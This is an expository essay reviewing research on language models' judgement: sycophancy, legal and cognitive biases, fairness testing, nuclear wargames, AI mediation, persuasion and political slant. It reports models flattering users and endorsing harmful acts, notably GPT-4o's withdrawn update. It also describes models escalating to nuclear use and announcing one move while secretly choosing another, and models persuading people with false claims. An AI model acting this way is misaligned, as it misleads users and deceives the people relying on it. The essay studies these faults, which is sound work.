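Moore and colleagues suspect that models encourage delusions partly because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training can produce this tendency without anyone intending it. Training based on a reward model or users' ratings rewards answers that people like. People like accurate and helpful answers, but they also like to hear that they are right, so a model can get more reward by being more useful or by being more agreeable.

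On a mathematics problem, a model gets no reward for agreeing with a user's wrong sum, because its answer is checked against a key. There is no key for whether a user was right to skip his sister's wedding, and the user who asks also rates the answer.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made this problem obvious. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

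Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company as saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That fits the mechanism above, but a product withdrawal is not a controlled experiment. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have found differences between the hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, so the instructions may also have contributed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's own specification for its models has a whole section against sycophancy, so a written rule was evidently not enough to counteract what the training had rewarded.

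### Advice about a quarrel

The withdrawn update was an extreme case, but milder flattery was common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who answered the same kinds of requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed those acts 47% of the time.

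The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0%, but only because of this selection. Individual Reddit users would sometimes have sided with the writer too, so the gap between a model and a typical person is smaller than 51 points.

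Cheng and colleagues then measured how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or challenged them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had made the chatbot either about as sycophantic as leading commercial models or much less so. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other.

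| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying how human the reply sounded | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Even so, on a seven-point scale, participants' belief that they were right rose by about one point and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point, which is a lot for one short conversation. A warmer or colder style made no significant difference to these judgements. Neither did telling participants that the reply came from AI, so a warning label probably wouldn't solve the problem.

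The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized. For the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the results don't show whether a sycophantic model is worse than a friend who always takes your side.

In Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same name, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be one reason for the effect. Participants still rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

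Even a difference that small can matter in training. If users rate challenging replies 5 out of 7 on average and flattering ones 5.45, each round of reinforcement learning favours flattery a little more unless something else in the training counteracts this. The people who could correct the ratings, such as the sister whose wedding the user missed, never see the conversation.

### Understanding emotion or knowing what people approve of

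Schlegel and colleagues conclude that models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions. The models may only have learned to recognize the response people approve of. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need situations in which the approved response differs from the right one.

The written exams can't separate them, because the right answer is by definition the one that experts or their theories approve of. But models score higher than the average person on these exams, so their answers reflect more than popular opinion. The videos test understanding more directly, because the model must infer what people are feeling and can't succeed just by giving an answer that others would approve of. The modest results on the videos count against the broad claim, although errors in processing the images could be as much to blame as poor understanding.

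Therabot's success bears on neither claim. A self-help book can relieve depression without understanding its reader, so a chatbot might do the same.

Moore's and Cheng's experiments separate approval from good judgement, and they favour the narrower claim, at least for models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-4o's sympathetic list of bridges would sound caring to anyone who missed the danger. Most onlookers thought the writers of the Reddit posts were wrong, but the models told the writers what they wanted to hear about half the time. The models disagreed with the writers in the other cases, so a tendency to please users can't be the whole explanation. The most likely explanation is that these models had learned a good deal about emotions but applied it unreliably when that meant disagreeing with the user.

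Researchers could test this further by describing the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each side. For example, a daughter might complain that the manager of her mother's care home ignores her, and the manager might complain that the daughter shouts at the staff. A model that understood the situation would give both of them compatible advice, while a sycophantic one would tell each that the other should apologize.

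## Experiments on biased judgement

Judges are supposed to disregard which side of a dispute is more likeable. Researchers can test whether they do by giving them several versions of the same case, changing one detail that should affect the decision and another that should not. Language models can decide the same cases, so this is one of the few kinds of messy problem where they can be compared with experienced professionals.

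### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, adapted a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each of 31 US federal judges had to decide whether to uphold a lower court's decision. Half the versions portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The precedent, an earlier ruling on a similar question, either supported the lower court or went against it.

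Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character.

The size of the sympathy effect is very uncertain because only about eight judges saw each of the four versions. The weak influence of precedent is better supported, since *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) found no precedent effects among 299 judges from seven countries in a related appeal. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), 91 students from elite US law schools decided the same appeal as the 31 judges but, unlike them, followed the precedent and ignored the sympathy.

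In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy didn't. Legal scholars call this approach formalist because it applies the rules without weighing broader considerations of fairness.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude wrote and the two researchers edited, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture, but a handful of failed prompts is weak evidence for that.

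### Which state's law applies

The follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a much drier case from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. Each judge had to choose which state's law governed the damages. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota, and either the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

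Wyoming has a firm rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers could therefore compare how judges behave under a rule and under a standard.

The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges' results were inconsistent and included some factual and legal errors.

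The judges were probably not guessing, although their score of 52% on a choice between two states is close to chance. Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft reports that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who always avoids the cap will score about 50% if the capped law is the right answer in about half the versions. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) also found some bias towards plaintiffs, though none towards the more sympathetic party.

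The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who normally have law clerks to research a technical question like this one and more than 50 minutes to think about it. The original experiments may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-5's perfect record under both the loose standard and the firm rule is still impressive, and it fits the general pattern of very high scores on questions that have a right answer.

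### Did the judges make mistakes?

*Silicon Formalism* defines an error as a departure from the law, but it acknowledges that a judge who applies a loose standard may be using the discretion the standard allows rather than making a mistake.

There is a good argument that the judges went wrong, at least in the war-crimes appeal. People with the same legal case should get the same result. A defendant who loses his appeal because he seems unpleasant has a fair complaint, but he can't easily raise it with a higher court because the judge's written reasons don't mention his unpleasantness.

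Posner is more sympathetic to the judges. In his lecture, he pointed out that law students apply the law rigidly too, and asked whether anybody would want them as judges. On this view, experienced judges have learned when following a rule would produce an unjust result. Models cannot easily learn this from published opinions, which give what he calls the "official story" of a decision and leave out much of what influenced the judge.

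The comparison with students is weaker than it seems. Judges may be better than students at weighing testimony or running a trial and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. They also can't reliably learn this from experience, because they rarely find out whether a sympathetic ruling was right, which makes the courtroom what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment. The sympathy effect appeared among the 31 judges but not among the 61, so it may not be typical of judges in general.

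Posner's reading fits the accident case better. Judges who repeatedly avoid a cap on damages may well believe that injured people deserve full compensation, which is a view about justice, whether or not they were entitled to act on it. Nobody can tell from these experiments alone how many judges held that view and how many misread the law.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and AI models balance law and justice. They collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on six sets of short cases. The people weighed the rules against the fairness of the result, but the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to do justice.

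This makes it unlikely that the models are formalists by nature. They seem to treat one instruction as the whole task. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, which Posner and Saran had not managed with GPT-4o, but they remained far more rigid than people. If a council used a model that behaved this way, whoever wrote the prompt would largely decide the case. The model would apply the closure policy if told to, but might ignore the policy if told to be fair to the residents.

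### Evidence in a different order

Ignoring sympathy doesn't make a model immune to other irrelevant influences. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, used six real Polish criminal cases in simplified form. Each case had a passage of evidence suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence, and the reader rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers made two changes that should not affect the rating:

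- They reversed the order of the two passages.
- They sometimes asked for a provisional rating after the first passage.

Participants in the original experiment failed this test. The 120 Polish participants, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, gave higher final ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. Earlier research had also found that making a provisional judgement makes the final one more extreme.

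Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials for each model and each set of instructions. GPT-4o's ratings clearly depended on the order of the evidence. Asking GPT-4o for a provisional rating also changed its final rating, though in a different pattern from people's. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, showed similar but weaker effects. None of the prompts emphasizing legal expertise, careful deliberation or giving reasons reliably removed these effects.

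The provisional rating may distort later judgement in the same way as the early guesses in Laban and colleagues' split-up conversations, where models built on their own first answers. The danger is realistic because an office that uses a model to screen cases is likely to ask for a preliminary view before the file is complete. A simple way to reduce order effects is to run the model on each case in both orders, which a court can't do with a human juror. The court could then average the two ratings, or send the case to a person if the ratings are far apart.

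### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Psychologists have studied many irrelevant influences on people's judgement besides order. In *A Manager and an AI Walk Into a Bar*, Yang Chen of Western University and colleagues ran 18 tests of common biases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used standard psychology questions and versions about stock control and other management decisions. In nearly half the tests, the models made the choices people typically make.

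INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025) reports that the models fell for the "Linda problem". In the usual version, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cares about discrimination, and people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The models were also overconfident and preferred information that supported their assumptions. But they avoided the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with a bad project because of the money already spent on it. They also avoided base-rate neglect, which is ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is.

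GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical answer but more biased on problems that depend on preferences. These biases may not always be mistakes. GPT models tended to avoid risk, for example, even when a riskier choice might have paid more on average. This is a mistake for a large company that makes thousands of small bets, but it may be sensible for a family deciding whether to insure its house. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that people's mental shortcuts work well in many circumstances, so developers who want to remove a bias from a model first have to decide whether it does more harm than good.

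Blake McShane and two colleagues studied an error that isn't open to this doubt, because their question had a right answer. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) describes one of their examples, in which terminally ill patients in group A lived 8.2 months on average and those in group B lived 7.5. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which group lived longer on average, or whether it was impossible to tell.

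The question also gave a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments had the same effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. That label has no bearing on which group lived longer, and 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same number. The models nearly always answered "group A" when p was 0.049, but gave that answer much less often when it was 0.051. Academic researchers had made the same mistake in earlier studies.

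McShane and colleagues added a warning from the American Statistical Association about such thresholds to the prompt, but the models still relied on them. A newer ChatGPT model, designed to reason in steps, distinguished even more sharply between results on either side of the threshold than the older ones did. McShane speculates that newer models are better at imitating human answers, including the mistakes.

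| Influence on the answer | Models compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading features of problems with a mathematical answer | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Weaker |
| Biases in problems that depend on preferences | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Stronger |
| Order of the evidence | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Weaker, but still there |
| Having given a provisional rating | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | Weaker, but still there |
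| A p-value just above or below 0.05 | Older ChatGPT models and a newer reasoning model | Stronger |

Which errors language models repeat may depend on how people write about them. Textbooks warn against the sunk cost fallacy, whereas thousands of scientific papers treat 0.05 as a sharp line without comment. This may explain the p-value result better than the idea that training fixes only the errors that have a right answer, since a checker could easily have marked that question. If so, the errors most likely to survive in language models are the ones that experts still make, and a panel of experts would be the least likely to notice them. This is a guess from a few studies, none of which tested the leading models of late 2026.

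Some apparent biases may not be stable enough to count as biases. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) examines earlier research that asked models to choose between two outcomes in moral dilemmas. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers, and Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold.

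### Changing only the name

All these errors can affect anyone, but a model may also treat some groups worse than others. Researchers test for this with paired prompts, which are two copies of a request that differ only in a name or a mention of the person's group. The war-crimes experiment shows why this comparison is necessary. The judges' written reasons looked entirely proper, and only comparing the two defendants revealed what had influenced the judges. Posner notes that the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its decision either.

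Suppose a council wants to check a model that recommends which older people should get a place in a care home. The council writes 1,000 applications and makes two copies of each, one for "Margaret Hughes" and one for "Fatima Begum". The model assesses every copy in a separate conversation, so it can't compare the two.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both get a place | 700 |
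| Neither gets a place | 220 |
| Only Hughes gets a place | 60 |
| Only Begum gets a place | 20 |

Hughes gets a place in 760 cases and Begum in 720, a gap of 4 percentage points. Because the copies differ only in the name, this is much stronger evidence of bias than a gap in the council's real records, where the two groups might also differ in health or income.

A model's answers are partly random, so some pairs would differ even if both copies had the same name. The council should therefore run identical copies as well. If the differences were only random, the 80 mismatched pairs would split roughly evenly, about 40 in each direction, and the gap would be close to zero. The layout of the two copies should also be identical, because Oh and Demberg's result suggests that the council may otherwise attribute an effect of the labels to the name.

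Moore and colleagues' stigma test was similar, but it varied a person's diagnosis instead of their name. It found substantial unequal treatment. Not every difference between such answers is unfair, because a diagnosis is sometimes relevant to a decision, though a name hardly ever is.

The sympathetic defendant did not sway GPT-4o, but that doesn't settle the question either. An open appeal to sympathy is easy to recognize and set aside, and lawyers have written a great deal about why it should not count. The influence of a name on a form is harder to notice. A name can also suggest a person's age or class as well as their ethnic group, so careful researchers use many names for each group. Researchers can test for political slant in the same way, by changing the party instead of the name.

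### Consistent and still wrong

Models generally give more uniform decisions than people do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Katz and Zamir found much less "noise", or unexplained variation, in models' decisions than in people's.

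Uniform decisions can still be badly biased. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is five years. Half the judges in a court give three years and half give seven, while a model always gives seven. Statisticians often measure overall error by squaring each decision's distance from the right answer and taking the average, which separates into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is how far the average sentence is from the right one, and noise is the standard deviation of the sentences, a measure of how widely they spread. The judges have a bias of zero and noise of 2, and the model has a bias of 2 and noise of zero. Both have an average squared error of 4.

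The judges' defendants can compare their sentences and see that something is wrong, but comparison won't reveal the model's error, because all its defendants serve two years too many. One judge's quirk also affects only the cases she hears, while a popular model with the same quirk would affect every court that used it. Once somebody discovers the model's error, though, correcting it is much easier than retraining hundreds of judges.

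Finding the error requires knowing the right sentence. The study of retired judges used their average sentence as its benchmark, which is reasonable because averaging cancels out much of the noise. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the judges share, such as treating a certain type of victim as less credible.

Paired prompts can also miss unequal outcomes. Suppose the model that allocates care-home places gives extra points to applicants whose relatives phone often. Applicants named Hughes and Begum get the same score whenever their applications otherwise match, so the model passes the test. But people without children and people whose families speak little English will still wait longer for a place. Whether that counts as unequal treatment depends on which definition of fairness the council adopts, and some definitions are incompatible with each other.

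Noise has some value in law, too. When judges disagree about similar cases, lawyers notice that the law is unsettled, and a higher court can hear the arguments and decide. If a model resolves every close case the same way, lawyers can't tell from its decisions that the cases were close. Posner said in his lecture that in such cases he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it."

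## Experiments on political conflict

Researchers have tested language models on three kinds of political work: acting in a conflict, helping other people settle one, and winning support for a decision. The results range from alarming to impressive, so one overall verdict on AI and politics would be misleading.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, which makes 21 games. Each turn went like this:

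1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
3. The program revealed both actions at once. The side that had escalated further gained territory, in proportion to the gap.
4. Any nuclear action carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made it more extreme. The rival saw the result but didn't know it was an accident.

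A game ended when one side had a decisive lead in territory, when somebody surrendered, when both sides launched all-out war, or when time ran out.

At least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 95% of the games. In about three-quarters of them, a model threatened cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the rival to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

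Press reports differ on whether the 95% figure refers to nuclear threats or actual use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats, while Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* applies it to use. Payne's paper gives 95% for both, but the figure for use may be a little too high because Payne counts every action above a certain level as nuclear use, including two that are only threats against cities.

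GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it had a deadline. It held back in games without one and lost all four against other models. When there was a deadline, it won six out of eight games and reached the level of nuclear use in every one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did.

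The rules explain some of this aggression. A model that made a concession would lose territory unless its rival conceded more. Threats against cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

The game's rules didn't force the models to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies loyal, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons during the game's 40 turns. Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities in the same scenario. No people played the game, so we don't know how many would have escalated under the same rules.

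### The same model without an opponent

Models gave much calmer answers on a benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, described 76 crises to eight models and asked them to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Threats of nuclear force were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

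GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and in Payne's it reached the level of nuclear use in 64% of its games. These figures count different things, since a game contains many decisions. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the others, its chance of doing so at least once in a game of 16 turns (about the average length) would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

The counting method therefore explains part of the gap, but probably less than half. The rest must come from the set-up. Jensen and colleagues' models had no opponent to outbid and no territory to win, and it is hard to say which difference matters most. League and Dawson (2026), who describe their own wargame between two AI players with a border dispute, say in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know*, that they don't know the cause either.

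The benchmark also showed that a model can change its answer when asked the same question again, which a single game would not reveal. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Human advisers also disagree with each other, and the study has no human answers for comparison, but a minister can usually see that her advisers disagree.

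### What a game without real stakes can show

Research on older models had already found a tendency to escalate. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run simulated countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation had eight countries and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Every model escalated at first, and none became more peaceful during a simulation. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

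In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to language models and national-security experts, a comparison that Payne's experiment lacks. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that they reacted strongly to the scenario's framing but hardly at all to the type of opponent.

None of these games has real stakes, and a model may have learned from fiction and strategy games that bold moves make a better story. But the experts in Lamparth's study faced no real stakes either, and they were still more cautious than the models. Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton University, suggests in an interview quoted by Common Dreams that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. If so, a real crisis might not make a model more careful, because the model would process it as just another text description.

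On the other hand, advising a leader is different from playing one. Payne's models played ambitious leaders with reputations to protect, while Jensen and colleagues' models only had to recommend an action and almost never recommended a nuclear strike. The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would advise a nuclear strike, but better evidence that its advice depends on how someone describes the problem. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of Jensen and colleagues' eight models choose nuclear options significantly more often. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland with eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasized coercion.

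This also matters outside military crises. For example, a council officer who writes that the care home's deficit "threatens the survival of the council" may get more drastic advice from an AI system than one who reports the same figures calmly.

### How the Habermas Machine looks for agreement

A mediator has a different job, which is to find something that people on both sides can accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published a system for this in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describe how it works:

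1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election, and shows the group the winner or the best few.
5. The members rank the statements and criticize the one that came first.
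6. The system writes new drafts that respond to the criticism, and the group considers those.

The simulated election can pick a compromise that a simple vote would not. Suppose five relatives disagree about the care home, and the system has drafted three statements: close it now, keep it open permanently, or keep it open for a year while engineers inspect the building.

| Predicted ranking, best to worst | Number of relatives |
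|---|---|
| Close, wait a year, keep open | 2 |
| Keep open, wait a year, close | 2 |
| Wait a year, close, keep open | 1 |

Waiting a year has the fewest first choices. But if the election compares the statements two at a time, waiting beats both closing the home and keeping it open by three votes to two. This result depends on accurate predictions, so it helps that the real members then rank and criticize the statements.

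The Habermas Machine did better than human mediators in a large British study, according to *Habermolt* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred its statements, and that these included dissenting views as well as the majority's. The advantage is clear but not large, since up to 44% did not prefer the AI version. It was also an advantage in writing statements, which is only part of a mediator's work. A professional mediator can also meet people separately, calm somebody down or notice that an argument about money is really about an old insult. Members of a Habermas Machine group never talk to each other directly.

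Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want debate steered towards consensus. A system that looks for widely acceptable wording may find a sentence vague enough for everybody to sign. The five relatives could all agree that "residents' safety comes first" and still disagree about whether to close the home. The statement would then hide their dispute over values without settling it.

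Pol.is, an older online tool, avoids this by showing a map of the disagreement. People vote on each other's statements, and the software groups those who vote alike. A council could learn from such a map that relatives and staff agree about repairs but not about cost, though it would still have to make the decision.

Later researchers have tried to involve more people. *Habermolt* points out that participants in AI-mediated debates still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but people sometimes change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, and they may miss that chance if they send a representative.

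### Debate champions against AI

Unlike a mediator, a persuader argues for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with people who were unusually good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

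All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The canvassers were professionals from a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
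| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but did not close it. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

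AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Nobody will impose those limits outside an experiment, so human campaigners would still be at a disadvantage.

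Participants could also donate any part of their own £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also strangers to their persuaders and communicated with them only in writing, whereas a canvasser may be much more persuasive in person.

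Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuading people to make a small gift to a well-known charity is a weak test of that claim, because many donors are glad to have given. But the result is some evidence against the broader view that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion in general.

### Why persuading is not judging

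Hackenburg and colleagues told the models which position to argue for, so the experiment did not test their ability to choose one, which is part of political judgement. A model that can persuade one person to accept the closure of a care home could probably persuade another to oppose it.

The way the models persuaded people is another reason to treat persuasion and good judgment about policy as separate skills. Across the groups of human persuaders and AI models, the average number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship with their sense that the other side had made things up. A persuader therefore loses little by keeping a false claim that a good judge of policy would discard.

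Public agreement is weak evidence that an AI system gave good political advice. If the system also explained the decision to the people affected, their approval may reflect the number of claims in the explanation rather than the quality of the advice.

### Measuring political slant

A persuasive model with a consistent political slant could influence many people, so developers have tried to measure slant. The simplest way is to give the model an opinion survey and see which party's voters answer similarly. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies in which the answers changed with the questions' wording or format, and one in which they became closer to random when the options were shuffled. Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone asks for help with a speech.

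In November 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses paired prompts, like the applications from Hughes and Begum. A model receives the same request from two political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grader checks whether the model put equal effort and quality into both, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused one side. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a method that uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily slanted. It tests for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage.

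Both methods examine real replies, which makes them more useful than a survey, and they can show when a model writes a strong speech for one party and a weak one for the other. But both companies used language models as graders, and a grader with the same slant as the model may fail to detect it.

Even a perfect grader would need to know what a neutral reply looks like. Suppose a model writes equally strong essays for and against closing the care home. That seems fair if the councillors disagree only about money and comfort, but it is misleading if engineers have found that the roof is about to fall in. Somebody has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and people's politics influence that decision. The political middle also differs from country to country, so a model can't be in the centre everywhere.

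The nuclear benchmark has the same difficulty. The models tested chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap could reflect prejudice or real differences in how the two countries behave. Jensen and colleagues decline to call it bias because doing so "would require a neutral reference point".

Researchers can check whether a model states falsehoods that favour one party, whether it refuses one side more often, and whether its answer changes when only the user's politics change. People on both sides can recognize failures on these checks as faults, but a model that passes them all may still lean one way in what it mentions.

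### Do high scores make a model ready for policy?

In *AI’s perfect scores won’t fix imperfect politics*, Turobov (2025) argues that benchmark scores mislead governments about what AI can do. Benchmarks don't test whether a model can weigh competing interests or understand who has power over whom, and developers improve whatever the benchmarks measure.

Turobov's example is the compensation scheme for people whom Britain's health service had infected with contaminated blood. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to assess the scheme as if it were serving on a high-level political committee, recommended rejecting the regulations and sending them back for immediate revision, with timelines, a budget allocation and an assessment of administrative capacity. Turobov considers this far from sensible politics, because the model treated a moral debt to the victims as a matter of procedure.

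The example is weaker than the argument because it is one answer from a model that is now old, and no official answered the same question for comparison. Turobov also judges the answer by his own sense of what is politically reasonable, and another reader might think that a scheme without a timeline also fails the victims.

The best reply to Turobov is that a model should be judged by whether decisions improve when the people who already make them have its help, rather than by whether it is ready to decide for itself. Ministers don't have to pass a test of political judgement before taking office either. Officials can use a model for parts of the work that somebody can check, such as summarizing a consultation or finding contradictions in a draft law, and high scores are relevant to those parts.

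That is a good argument for trying AI in government, but it doesn't answer Turobov's main point, which is that a council can't tell from a high score whether to trust a recommendation. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's games than it did on Jensen and colleagues' questions, although its benchmark scores were the same. Turobov proposes testing models on a common core, including human rights, and adding modules for particular countries and institutions. The core might work for widely shared principles, but somebody would have to write the answers for the modules, and in a divided country the two sides would write different ones.

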